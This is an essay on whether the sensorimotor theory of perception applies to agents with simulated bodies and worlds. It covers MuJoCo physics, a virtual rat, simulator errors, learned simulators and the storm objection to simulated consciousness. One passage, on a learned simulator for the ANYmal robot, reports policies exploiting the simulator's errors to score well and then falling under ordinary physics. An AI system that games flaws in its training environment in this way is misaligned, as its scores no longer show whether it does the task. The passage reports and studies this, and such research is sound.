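# Sensorimotor contingency theory and agents whose bodies and worlds are simulated

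## The sensorimotor theory and the question a simulated body raises

In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë published the sensorimotor theory, an account of what it is to perceive. It holds that an animal sees, hears or feels something by using a practical grasp of how its sensory input changes as it moves. Optics and mechanics determine those changes for an animal. Researchers now train agents whose bodies and surroundings exist only inside a computer, where software determines the changes instead. It is not obvious what the theory implies about such agents.

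O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, introduce the idea with the example of a team of engineers who steer a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable, so the screens and dials no longer make sense and the levers no longer do what they used to. The engineers can recover by pressing buttons one at a time and watching what changes on the panel. From the structure of the changes, they can work out which buttons move the vessel and which lights belong to the sensors on its hull.

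In this analogy, the brain is in the engineers' position. Nothing in a nerve signal marks whether it comes from the eye or the skin, or whether it is going to the eye muscles or the leg. Seeing differs from touching in how the incoming signals change when the outgoing ones move the body.

### Sensorimotor laws and their two classes

A sensorimotor contingency, or sensorimotor law, is a lawful relation between an agent's movements and the changes they cause in its sensory input. "Contingency" here means dependence, not chance. In vision, the pattern of light on the retina expands as the body moves forward and contracts as it moves back. In hearing, a step towards the source of a sound makes the sound louder but hardly alters its frequency. In touch, a sponge gives way when the fingers press it, and O'Regan holds in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*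 that its softness consists in this fact. O'Regan calls such laws objective. They are facts about how an agent and its surroundings interact, and an outside observer could in principle write them down without knowing what, if anything, the agent feels.

O'Regan and Noë divide the sensorimotor laws into apparatus laws, which come from the sense organ, and object laws, which come from the thing sensed. Suppose someone is looking at a long straight line. If the eye turns upward, away from the line, the line's image on the curved retina bends, and the strip of active brain tissue changes from fat in the middle to a thin banana shape. This change follows an apparatus law, because it is explained by the shape of the eye and the uneven spread of its receptors. If the eye instead moves along the line, and the line is long enough, the same receptors stay stimulated and nothing changes. This follows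 an object law about straightness. It would hold even if the retina were corrugated or the fibres of the optic nerve were scrambled, because a line that slides along its own length looks the same as before. An agent could therefore learn the law whatever format its input arrived in, even if its eye were an array of numbers.

Touch reveals many of the same properties of objects, but under different laws. A hand does not feel a cup from a point of view or from a distance, and lighting does not change how the cup feels. O'Regan and Noë roughly match the two classes of laws to psychology's old distinction between sensation and perception. Apparatus laws underlie sensation, which is the way a stimulus affects the senses, and object laws underlie the perception of things.

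### Mastery, and why a still hand can have it

The theory also requires a perceiver to have mastery of the laws, which is practical, unspoken knowledge that an agent shows by using them. A camera swinging on a rope is subject to apparatus laws but has no such mastery. Few people could describe how a convex surface distorts as the eye moves across it, but people with a new glasses prescription see distortions for a while whenever they move their heads, because the image shifts by unfamiliar amounts. Degenaar and O'Regan (2015), in *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, compare this knowledge to the ability to ride a bicycle, since a rider stays upright over bumps and in wind without access to the details of how. Mastery in this thin sense requires little, and O'Regan and Noë grant a form of it even to a missile guidance system.

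In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) cites people born blind with cataracts who later had surgery as a case of input without mastery. After surgery, light reached their retinas and they reported colour and movement, but one patient could tell that the blur in front of him was a face only because a voice came from it. Noë calls this experiential blindness. A sceptic can reply that years without stimulation had stunted the visual cortex, so the sensations themselves were abnormal. Noë admits that this reply has some force and looks for a cleaner case in healthy people who wear distorting lenses.

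The perceiver must also be exercising the mastery now. An adult has learned the laws for a vast number of things but uses very few of them at any given moment. Someone looking at a bottle uses the laws for bottles and not those for pitchers, such as the law that the handle disappears from view when the pitcher turns. Without this condition, the theory would imply that people always perceive everything they have learned to perceive.

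Exercising mastery does not require motion, though. Suppose a blind person holds a bottle without moving their hand. The receptors in the skin adapt, even the feeling of temperature fades, and very little signal reaches the brain, but the person still feels a bottle. O'Regan and Noë attribute this to the person's readiness for what would happen if the hand moved. Sliding it slightly would bring the smoothness of glass, moving it up would let the fingers close around the narrower neck, and moving it down would bring the roughness of the paper label. They took the example, and much of their theory, from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay. They also found a similar idea in the work of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person who knows how thimbles look is ready to anticipate how one will look from closer up but need not actually do so. O'Regan and Degenaar, in *What is the brain doing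 in the sensorimotor theory?*, add the example of a jeweller who sits motionless while soldering a ring but is exercising a skill the whole time.

O'Regan and Degenaar think such readiness does not require a stored forecast for every movement the agent could make, and they use the colour red as an example. The light that a red surface reflects differs a great deal between a white room and a blue one, but the relation between the eye's response to the illumination and its response to the surface stays fixed. If **u** stands for the responses of the three types of colour receptor to the illuminating light, and **v** for their responses to the light from the surface, then **v** = A**u**, where A is a 3 × 3 matrix that differs from colour to colour. The brain need only check that the changes in its input are compatible with the matrix for red, without predicting each one. By the same reasoning,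 a trained network could have mastery without containing anything an engineer would recognise as a list of laws.

Briefly flashed pictures look like a counterexample to the sensorimotor theory. People can pick out a target in a series of pictures that changes every 125 milliseconds, which is too fast for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë reply that viewers can recognize familiar things from a few distinctive features. They cite an experiment by Nazir and O'Regan with three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, each of which vanished as soon as the viewer's eyes moved. Viewers needed hundreds of trials to learn to tell the three apart, and they often failed again when a symbol appeared as little as half a degree from its usual place. This is good evidence that people learn to see by moving their eyes, but weaker evidence that seeing consists in knowing how such movements would change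 what the eyes take in, because someone who thinks eye movements are only useful training could also accept the result.

### Experience as something an agent does

The theory nevertheless makes the stronger claim that perceptual experience is the exercise of these skills, not something the exercise produces. Degenaar and O'Regan call this a constitutive claim. O'Regan and Degenaar compare perceptual experience to skiing. Nobody searches for the place in the brain that generates skiing, because skiing is an interaction between a person and a slope, and the brain helps make that interaction possible.

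On the more familiar view, the brain builds an internal picture of the outside world, and activity in that picture gives rise to experience. Noë calls this the "input-output picture," a name he takes from the philosopher Susan Hurley. He compares the role it gives movement in seeing to that of carrying a camera to the right spot, which matters only because the camera has to be there. The photograph comes out the same however the camera got there.

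O'Regan and Noë object that an internal picture leaves experience unexplained. A scientist who found the exact pattern of brain activity that accompanies seeing red could still ask why it goes with red rather than green, or with any experience at all. In *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) argue that the sponge example shows how to avoid this problem. We can easily imagine the brain process behind softness occurring with a feeling of hardness, but it is much harder to imagine pressing a sponge, finding that it yields, and having it feel hard.

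Softness is the theory's most favourable case, however. O'Regan concedes that colours and smells do not seem to involve acting on anything, and he describes the attempt to explain every sensation in the same way as a wager. The wager may fail, but it matters a good deal for how we assess artificial agents. If brain tissue produced experience, we would ask what an artificial agent is made of, or whether its circuits copy the right process. If experience is a skilled activity, we would instead examine what the agent does and can do, and the lack of a brain would not by itself rule out experience.

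### A simulated rat

A simulated body is a description in computer memory of jointed parts with shapes, masses and sensors. A physics engine computes, in small time steps, how simulated bodies move and touch. A renderer computes what a simulated camera would record. A policy, which is a trained program and usually a neural network, turns the agent's sensory input into actions.

Many researchers use a physics engine called MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). The first example in Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the software is a ten-line text file that lists a floor, a light and a box in mid-air. A short program then calls one function repeatedly, advancing the simulation by one step each time, until ten seconds of simulated time have passed. During that time, the box drops to the floor. Gravity is a setting that the user can change between any two steps.

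A useful example is the simulated rat in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, whose body Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built in MuJoCo from measurements of laboratory rats. It has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, meaning the policy can move it in 38 independent ways. A camera on the head supplies a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Other sensors report the angles and speeds of the joints, which way is up, and contact at the paws. The rat's skin is cosmetic, and a separate set of shapes beneath it determines what the body collides with.

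Merel and colleagues used rewards to train a single network on four tasks. The rat had to run along a corridor and jump its gaps, collect blue orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 ± 100 milliseconds apart. The policy received no cue indicating the task, so it also had to identify it from the camera image.

At each step of the simulation, the policy receives the camera image and body readings and sends commands to the rat's actuators, the simulated counterparts of muscles. The physics engine computes the resulting forces, including those where the paws meet the ground, and then the body's next state. The renderer computes the view from the camera's new position, which the policy receives with fresh body readings. When the rat turns its head left, the corridor shifts right in the image, and when it runs towards a gap, the gap grows. These relations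 between movement and sensation have the form of the sensorimotor laws that O'Regan and Noë described, although here software computes the effects of optics and mechanics.

The 2019 simulated rat solved its tasks but often moved in ways that real rats do not. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) first trained a policy to imitate recordings of freely moving rats, then reused the learned movements in new tasks such as foraging. The policy sets the torques at the joints and receives body readings, touch and task-specific input such as a scent gradient. The resulting movement is much more like a rat's, but a natural gait is not itself evidence of mastery, because the theory is about how an agent uses the link between its movements and its input.

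### What has to be decided, and in what order

Some researchers already count such agents as embodied. The definition in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) covers any autonomous "physical, biological, or simulated" system that is in feedback with an environment through sensors and actuators. Calling the rat embodied by this definition leaves open whether it perceives anything in the sensorimotor theory's sense.

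The sensorimotor theory is about the whole circuit in which each motor command alters the next image, so the rat can't be judged by its network alone. The network takes in images at one end and sends out motor commands at the other. This matches the layout that *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes to mainstream AI, where perception comes before action, but the network is only one part of the circuit. The rat also wouldn't have to perceive as a living rat does. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, concludes from Noë's work that a system with different senses or different possible actions would have different sensorimotor laws, and so a different perceptual experience.

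The question is whether an agent with a simulated body and world meets the theory's conditions for perceiving. The first step is to write down the laws that the physics engine and the renderer set, because without laws the agent has nothing to master. The next is to settle whether the agent really interacts with anything, given that its world is a computation, and whether it matters that programmers chose the laws. There is little point in testing the policy for mastery before then.

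O'Regan and Noë differ on what an agent needs beyond mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. O'Regan turned to robots that feel, and set further conditions that a machine might meet. *On the "feel" of things*, by O'Regan and Erickson-Davis, discusses the prospect of such robots together with the ethics of AI. Noë turned to the living being in its world, and had already suggested in 2004 that a robot seems to lack the kind of unity that living things have. An agent might meet one set of conditions and not the other, so anyone judging the agents that researchers have built has to apply each set separately.

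## Writing down the laws that a physics engine sets

Researchers have to measure an animal's sensorimotor laws, but a simulated agent's laws follow from the simulator's code and the file that describes the agent's body and surroundings. Anyone who has the code and the file can write the laws down and work out where they differ from optics and mechanics.

### One step of the loop

MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, gives the order of the calculations in a time step. To push off with a hind leg, the simulated rat's policy sends a command, u, which contains one number for each actuator. A simple motor produces a force in proportion to its number. A simulated muscle responds more slowly, because the number first raises an internal activation, which then produces the force. The engine multiplies each force by a moment arm, the effective length of a lever, to find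 how strongly the force turns each joint.

By this point the engine has already computed, from the joint angles, where every body part is and which shapes are touching. It still has to find the contact forces. This is the hardest part of the step, because the floor's push on one paw depends on every other force on the body, including the floor's push on the other paws. MuJoCo treats the contacts as one optimisation problem and solves for them together. The equation of motion links the forces to the movement:

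M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here v̇ is the acceleration of the joints and M is their inertia. The term c includes gravity and the forces that arise from the body's own motion, such as the outward pull on a swinging leg. On the right, τ represents the applied forces, including those from the actuators, and f represents the contact forces. The matrix Jᵀ converts the contact forces into forces at the joints.

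Once the engine has the acceleration, it moves time forward by a small step h, usually a few milliseconds. In the simplest scheme, the new velocity is the old one plus h times the acceleration, and the new position is the old one plus h times the new velocity. The renderer then draws the new view, and the policy sends its next command. Many simulations run several physics steps for each command.

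### The law as a function

Two functions summarise the whole cycle. Let x be the complete state of the simulated world, meaning the position and velocity of everything in it and the activation of any muscles. The world update F takes the state and a command and returns the next state, x′ = F(x, u). The sensing function S takes a state and returns what the agent's sensors deliver, s = S(x). Putting one inside the other gives

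s′ = S(F(x, u))

This composition is the sensorimotor law. For any situation x, it gives the input that would follow each command the agent might send. Some changes in input would happen whatever the agent did, as when a ball rolls past. To isolate the changes that a movement causes, one can start from the same x and compare the input after two commands, such as turning the head and keeping it still.

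A simulator makes this comparison easy. If a researcher reloads a saved state and repeats the command, MuJoCo returns an identical next state, provided the software version and the type of computer are the same. The researcher can therefore put the simulated rat back at the edge of the same gap as often as necessary and try a different movement each time, which nobody can do with a living rat.

In the formula, apparatus laws come from S, which includes the camera's focal length and pixel grid. Changing either alters how everything looks. Object laws come from properties of the world that F updates, such as the size of a ball or the stiffness of a cushion, and changing one of these alters only what the agent senses of that object. The division is imperfect, because the softness of a fingertip is a property of a sense organ but enters the calculation through the contact forces in F.

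### Four structures in the loop

The composed function includes the body and the world but not the policy. This matters because people have used "sensorimotor contingency" both for what would follow from any possible movement and for patterns that appear only when an agent moves in a particular way. *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) distinguishes four structures, each of which takes more of the agent into account than the one before, and illustrates them with a person squeezing a sponge between finger and thumb.

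| Structure | What it consists of | What it depends on | In the sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | The input that would follow every possible motor command | Body and surroundings | Pressure rises as the grip closes and vanishes when the fingers are wider apart than the sponge |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The paths the agent can actually take, given how it responds to its input | The above, plus the agent's internal activity | The person squeezes until the resistance reaches some level, lets go, and squeezes again |
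| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern within the habitat that helps with a task | The above, plus the task | How far the fingers travel before they turn back separates soft sponges from hard ones |
| Sensorimotor strategy | An organisation of coordinations that the agent uses because it is better by some standard | The above, plus the standard | A worker sorting thousands of sponges settles on a number of squeezes that is quick but accurate enough |

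The later paper *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* (Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues, 2014) matches the strategy with what the psychologist Jean Piaget called a scheme, a sequence of coordinations such as a baby's sucking, swallowing and breathing. "Scheme" has since become a common name for the fourth structure.

The physics engine and the renderer determine only the sensorimotor environment. Two simulated rats with the same body in the same maze share this environment, even if one has a trained network and the other sends random motor commands. To describe it mathematically, Buhrmann and colleagues treat the motor command as a free variable and ask how the sensory input changes with it while everything else stays fixed. To describe the sensorimotor habitat, they include the agent's internal activity in the equations, so that the command depends on earlier input.

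They also built a small simulated agent to show why the distinction is useful. It moves left and right along a line and meets bell-shaped bumps, some narrow and some wide. Its only sensor measures how fast the height in front of it is changing. If b(p) is the height of the bump at position p, and v is the agent's speed, the reading is b′(p)·v, the slope of the bump times the speed. The bumps vary in height and position, so the agent can't tell from a single reading whether a bump is narrow or wide. An evolutionary search found a small neural network that can distinguish the two kinds by moving the agent. The agent swings back and forth on a narrow bump, creeping towards the peak, and moves away from a wide one.

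The sensorimotor environment explains part of this behaviour. Moving right on the left slope gives the same reading as moving left on the right slope. Buhrmann and colleagues correctly predicted from this symmetry that an agent with its motor signal reversed would still tell the bumps apart, but would scan them from the opposite side. They could not work out from the sensorimotor environment why the agent swings on one bump and leaves the other, so they had to analyse the network.

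The fourfold scheme also helps clarify O'Regan and Noë's odd claim that even a broken missile guidance system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery" of its laws. The broken missile may still fly in regular patterns, so it has a habitat, but it has no coordinations because none of those patterns help it track a plane. Mastery therefore can't be determined from the simulator's code alone.

### A sphere and a sponge

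The laws themselves can be simple. Suppose a simulated camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and looks straight at a sphere with a radius of 0.1 metres. An ordinary renderer treats the camera as a pinhole, so the width of the sphere's image is roughly

w = 2fr/Z

where f is the focal length, r the radius and Z the distance to the sphere's centre. At 2 metres, the image is 2 × 500 × 0.1 / 2 = 50 pixels across. At 1 metre, it is 100 pixels across. The exact formula has √(Z² − r²) in place of Z, because the camera sees the sphere's edge slightly in front of its centre, and it gives 50.1 and 100.5 pixels. Geometrical optics gives the same figures for a real pinhole camera.

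The image grows faster as the camera gets closer. At 2 metres, moving 1 centimetre closer widens it by a quarter of a pixel, which may alter little more than the shading at the edge. At 1 metre, the same movement adds a whole pixel. Dividing the image's width by its growth rate gives the time the camera would take to reach the sphere's centre, which the width alone does not give. If the camera approaches at half a metre per second, then at 1 metre the image is 100 pixels wide and growing by 50 pixels per second, so the time is 2 seconds. The focal length and the radius cancel out in the division, so an agent could use this relation without having learned either.

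For touch, suppose a finger presses a simulated sponge that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre. The finger sinks by the force divided by the stiffness, so a push of 5 newtons moves it 5/500 = 0.01 metres, or 1 centimetre. At a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, the same push would move it only a millimetre. On O'Regan's account, softness consists in this yielding, and here a single number in a text file determines how much the sponge yields to a given force.

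Real sponges get stiffer as they compress. MuJoCo can imitate this because it lets the user add terms in the square and cube of the displacement to a joint's stiffness. With a cubic term of 5 million newtons per cubic metre, the same 5-newton push sinks the finger about 6.8 millimetres instead of 10, and each further millimetre takes more force than the last. How well the simulation matches a real sponge then depends on how carefully someone has measured one.

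### What the usual simulator leaves out

The match is less good for the eye. O'Regan and Noë list several apparatus laws as typical of vision, and an ordinary simulated camera lacks some of them. An animal's view goes blank when it blinks, but the simulated camera never blinks. An animal's eye has to focus, so looking at something near blurs what is far away, whereas a pinhole camera shows everything equally sharply. The centre of the retina has far more receptors for detail and colour than the edge, so an animal sees a thing in more detail when it turns its eye towards it. The simulated rat gains almost no detail this way because the pixels of its image are evenly spaced.

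Even a straight line no longer bends in the image when the camera turns, because a pinhole camera projects onto a flat surface. But the object law about straightness still holds.

A programmer could add all the missing laws by inserting blank frames, blurring distant objects and warping the image so that the centre gets more pixels. Most programmers don't, because their agents do their tasks without these laws.

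### What the engine adds

Simulation also introduces laws of its own. Time moves in steps, and each step contains a small error. With 2-millisecond steps and the simple scheme described above, a body that falls freely for one second drops 4.915 metres, whereas Galileo's law gives 4.905. Halving the step halves the error. If the step is much too large, the errors grow until the simulation becomes unstable. MuJoCo automatically resets the state when a position or speed becomes unacceptably large, and this reset has no counterpart in mechanics.

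MuJoCo's sensor readings are also delayed. Its step function ends as soon as it has updated the state, so the readings it leaves describe the positions before the update. An image rendered at that moment also shows the old positions, unless the program recomputes the positions first. A finger moving at half a metre per second travels 1 millimetre during a delay of 2 milliseconds. The delay is part of the law that a policy has to learn, but it does not make simulated perception peculiar, because animals' nerves are slower than that.

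MuJoCo draws a mesh as the user made it, but for collisions it replaces the mesh with its convex hull, the shape that a tightly stretched skin would form around it. If a cup is made from one mesh, the camera can see down into it, but a finger stops at the rim. Users can avoid this by building the cup from several convex pieces. Newton, another physics engine, handles hollow shapes directly, as its *MuJoCo Integration* explains. In a carelessly built simulation, then, sight and touch reveal different objects rather than one object under different laws.

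Engines depart furthest from mechanics in how they handle contact between solid things. In an ideal rigid contact, two bodies never overlap, they push each other apart but never pull together, and they push only while they touch. MuJoCo relaxes these rules to make the calculation faster and more stable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of simulated hands, explains that bodies in such an engine overlap by an amount equal to the load times a compliance that the user can choose. If the compliance between the finger and the sponge were a tenth of a millimetre per newton, the 5-newton push would sink the finger another half a millimetre, and the sponge would feel slightly softer than its stiffness implies. A sliding object can also receive a force across a small gap.

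MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact as more realistic, since every real material gives a little. This is a fair point about rubber fingertips, but it is less convincing for a test that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports. A humanoid robot dropped onto the floor overlapped with it by tens of millimetres in MuJoCo but stayed above it in the Dojo engine. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) also notes that, in comparisons with real-world data, current engines still fail to capture contact accurately.

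Physics engines make different errors. Bullet and PhysX, which researchers use for robots, started out in animation and games, and according to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), their developers cared more about plausible-looking motion than accurate contact. A flat floor should resist a sliding box equally in every direction, so the possible friction forces form a round cone. These engines simplify the cone to a pyramid, which biases friction towards the pyramid's corners. A robot would therefore have to push a box harder in some directions than in others. MuJoCo keeps the round cone, but its soft contacts can produce unphysical effects when things slip, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021).

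These errors need not be a problem for the sensorimotor theory. A floor with a preferred direction is bad mechanics, but pushing and sliding on it are still related by a perfectly regular law, which an agent could master even though it is wrong about our world.

Some errors can disrupt the regularity itself. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that correctly places a can in a basket.

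PhysX detects no overlap between the can and the basket, then one physics step later detects the can inside the basket's wall and throws it out. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* presents a tool that records every physics step and flags any object that speeds up more than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. Such ejections were frequent in tests of more than ten robot-control models. The step that causes the ejection falls between two camera frames, so the images show the can flying off but not what launched it. The world update F still determines the outcome from the full state x, but the robot receives only s, which may contain no sign of the coming ejection.

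### Simulators learned from data

A learned world simulator replaces the separate world update and sensing function with a neural network, trained on recordings to predict the next input from past inputs and actions. During a long run, the network makes new predictions from its earlier ones, so small errors can build up.

When the simulated rat looks away from a ball, a physics engine keeps the ball's position in memory, so the ball is there when the rat looks back. A network that predicts images stores no such position and has to reconstruct the ball from what remains of earlier images. If it fails, the ball may return changed or not at all. The object laws then hold only as far as the network's training and memory support them.

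*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured how such laws can fail, using a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The audit rebuilt the simulator from 10,000 rows of recorded walking. The rebuilt versions predicted new recordings accurately, but when policies trained in them ran under ordinary simulated physics, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. In the learned simulators, the robot had fallen in at most about one of 512 episodes (0.2%) under the same policies.

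The difference arose because the recordings included no falls, so the network could not learn what falling is like. Even when it received the true history of a robot about to fall, it predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies had also moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy. They had reached a region where the simulator's errors favoured them, which researchers call model exploitation.

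*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that this is to be expected, since reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns a high score, and errors in the simulator can produce one. It proposes training the simulator in a game against an opponent that looks for the policy whose simulated score differs most from its real-world score. The simulator learns to reduce that difference.

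The ANYmal policies are an awkward case for the sensorimotor theory. They were well adapted to a world in which legs hardly ever give way, and their failure under ordinary physics does not show that they lacked mastery of that world's laws. But a network's predictions far from its training data may not follow stable laws. One would have to check whether the same movement in similar situations keeps producing similar sensory input, because accuracy on recorded walking does not establish this.

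### How alike the laws must be

A simulated agent's laws will therefore differ from an animal's, by anything from a fraction of a pixel to a great deal. Whether this matters depends on how finely the theory distinguishes between sets of laws.

In a commentary published alongside O'Regan and Noë's 2001 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accused the theory of "sensorimotor chauvinism". They asked readers to imagine a being whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours. Some of its apparatus laws would differ from ours, so the theory seems to imply that its visual experience would differ too. Clark and Toribio saw no reason to think that every such difference affects experience. Simulation makes the worry more vivid, because small numerical differences are common between versions of MuJoCo. A routine update could change the rat's laws in a distant decimal place,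 and it would be odd to conclude that the rat now sees differently.

O'Regan and Noë replied that the answer depends on the level of description. They count using a device that turns a camera image into vibrations on the skin as a kind of seeing, but only at a coarse level, where some of the laws of vision still apply. Creatures with very different bodies can have largely the same experiences at that level. They accept that physical differences bring differences in experience at a finer level, because only a body like ours could have exactly our relations between movement and sensory input.

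In *Is Seeing All It Seems?*, Clark (2002) took this as an admission that every sensorimotor difference changes experience, and objected that the theory should leave the matter to experiment. Clark suggested that the fine details of eye movement affect conscious experience only if they affect what a creature can think about and decide through planning and reasoning. The proposal would solve the problem of the software update, but it would leave little to say about a simple policy that reacts without planning.

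The chauvinism charge concerns what an agent's experience is like, and it is a weaker objection to the claim that the agent perceives. If the simulated rat never blinks and sees everything in focus, the 2001 reply implies that it would see differently from a living rat, but not that it fails to see. At the coarse grain, the image still expands as the rat moves forward, and nearer things still hide those behind them.

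The philosopher Ned Block raised a related objection, that the theory never says which laws determine conscious experience. He and O'Regan debate it at length in *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (O'Regan and Block, 2012). Block cites an experiment by Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy, who asked people to pick up rectangular blocks at angles from 5 to 70 degrees away from where they were looking. Their grip was about equally accurate at every angle, although conscious discrimination is roughly ten times worse at 70 degrees than at 5. Some laws that guide the hand therefore seem not to affect how things look. Block thinks the only way to identify the laws that do is to ask which ones match conscious experience, which would assume what the theory is meant to explain.

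O'Regan answered that every law the brain is tuned to counts, meaning every law that makes a difference to the organism's behaviour. Being able to grasp a block in the corner of one's eye is then part of what it is like to see it there, and so is being unable to make out its details. Block also asked for a single law common to seeing, imagining and dreaming of red. O'Regan replied that in all three cases the brain registers the laws of red as applying, whether or not they do. Block objected that "tuned" and "registering" are metaphors.

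We can at least apply O'Regan's criterion to a simulated agent, whose conscious experience we can't consult. But changing the friction of the floor will change how almost any simulated body moves, even if its policy sends random commands. To meet the criterion, the law has to make a difference through how the policy uses its input.

One policy might brake when the approaching sphere's image reaches a width of 100 pixels, and another when that width divided by its rate of growth falls to 2 seconds. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a speed of half a metre per second, both brake at 1 metre. If the focal length is doubled, the first policy brakes at 2 metres, because its rule depended on the old focal length. The second still brakes at 1 metre, because the focal length cancels out. By O'Regan's criterion, the apparatus law that ties image width to distance counts for the first agent and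 not for the second, although the same renderer produced the images for both.

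## Deciding whether the agent really interacts with anything

Both braking policies respond to a sphere that exists only as numbers in a computer's memory. A critic could accept that these numbers obey laws and still argue that simulating an interaction doesn't make the policies interact with anything, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet.

### The storm objection

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) traces the comparison to the philosopher John Searle and adds that a simulated kidney filters no blood. In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside think they are conversing in Chinese, but Searle holds that neither the person nor the whole system understands it, and that the same is true of a computer running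 a program. Critics suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, doubts that our intuitions about the Chinese room are reliable, because we imagine a person leafing through a book. To match a current language model, that person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes of error-free work.

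The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives the main current version of the storm objection. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that a simulation usually lacks the causal powers and material properties of the thing it simulates. Rain involves water and digestion involves food, so a computer that simulates them doesn't wet or digest anything. A simulation is certain to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for that thing, so a simulated brain would certainly be conscious only if the right computation were enough for consciousness, a view known as computational functionalism.

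Seth doubts this view, because brains have no clean division between software and hardware, and suggests that only living things are conscious. In his commentary *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the turn to biology but thinks Seth relies too heavily on the theory that brains work by predicting their input. In another commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. The storm objection doesn't depend on either point. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Seth thinks that if computational functionalism is false, digital AI very probably can't be conscious, whether or not consciousness requires life.

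Other replies address the storm example itself. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, gives the counterexample of a simulated calculator, which really adds. Seth can accept this, because adding is a computation, but the example shows that we have to know what a thing consists of before we can tell whether a simulation of it is the real thing. The blog post *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness* allows that the storm example clarifies what simulations are, but denies that it is an argument by itself. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees with Seth that a film of a brain is not conscious, but argues that this tells us nothing about a physical machine whose parts affect one another in the way that matters for consciousness.

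Seth's argument is about consciousness, and it doesn't treat simulated bodies as a special case. The 2025 paper counts as AI any digital system with "real or virtual interactions" with bodies and environments, so the argument applies equally to a digital controller inside a metal robot. To apply it to interaction, we have to ask which parts of an interaction a simulation only represents, as with rain, and which it actually carries out, as with addition. The answer depends on how much of the agent is simulated.

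### A real policy with a simulated body

Suppose the simulated rat's policy runs on one computer and MuJoCo on another, with a cable between them. When the policy commands a hind leg to push, its computer sends voltages down the cable, which change the contents of the other computer's memory. Those contents determine the voltages sent back, and so the policy's next command. Every step in this loop is physical cause and effect, although no physical leg pushes on a physical floor.

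The storm objection holds for running, because running takes a body with mass and ground to push against, and the simulated rat has neither. But the policy actually sends commands, rather than simulating sending them, and what it receives really depends on what it sent. Similarly, a pilot in a flight simulator really steers without flying.

Schwitzgebel similarly argues, on behalf of AI in general, that AI systems do more than compute because they have sensors, effectors and physical parts. One that emitted microwaves, for example, could cook a turkey. This argument supports the case for a physical robot more than the case for the simulated rat, whose commands only change another computer's memory. So does the sensorimotor theory require more than an exchange of signals?

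O'Regan and Noë's reply to Ned Block gives some guidance. Block imagined a paralysed and almost completely blind person, whose vision would follow sensorimotor laws so simple that someone could program them into a laptop. Yet the laptop, he argued, would surely not see. O'Regan and Noë replied that storing the laws is not the same as mastering them, and they found it hard to see how a machine without a body could master them.

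Unlike the laptop, the rat's policy has something to move, and its input changes when it does so. The dispute is about whether that something is a body in the required sense, a question the 2001 reply does not consider. However, O'Regan and Noë say they agree with functionalists that "it is the input/output relations that matter", not the material the brain is made of.

Seth argues that intelligence is mostly a matter of doing things, so an accurate enough simulation of it may count as real intelligence, as when a computer plays chess. On the sensorimotor theory, perceiving is also something an agent does. But O'Regan and Degenaar compare perceiving to skiing, which requires a slope, so perceiving may also require a real environment to interact with.

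Perceiving is closer to chess than to a storm, because a sensorimotor law is defined in terms of movements, sensory input and a lawful relation between them, not any material. To defend the storm objection, someone would have to argue that a movement must shift matter from one place to another, in which case the simulated rat never moves and no sensorimotor laws apply to it. But the theory's explanations use only a broader sense of movement, which covers anything that changes how an agent's sensors are placed in its surroundings. The rat moves in this sense whenever the camera's position changes in MuJoCo's memory. The law about straight lines, for instance, doesn't depend on the eye's weight.

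### When the nervous system is simulated too

Suppose that a program computes the activity of every neuron in a rat's brain and passes the result to simulated muscles. Numbers representing the voltages of nerve cells determine numbers representing muscle tension. These determine the body's position, and through it the numbers representing the retina's response. Physically, one part of a computer's memory is still changing another, as before. But the storm objection can now apply to the controller itself, because this program might only describe what a real controller would do, whereas the 2019 policy was a real controller.

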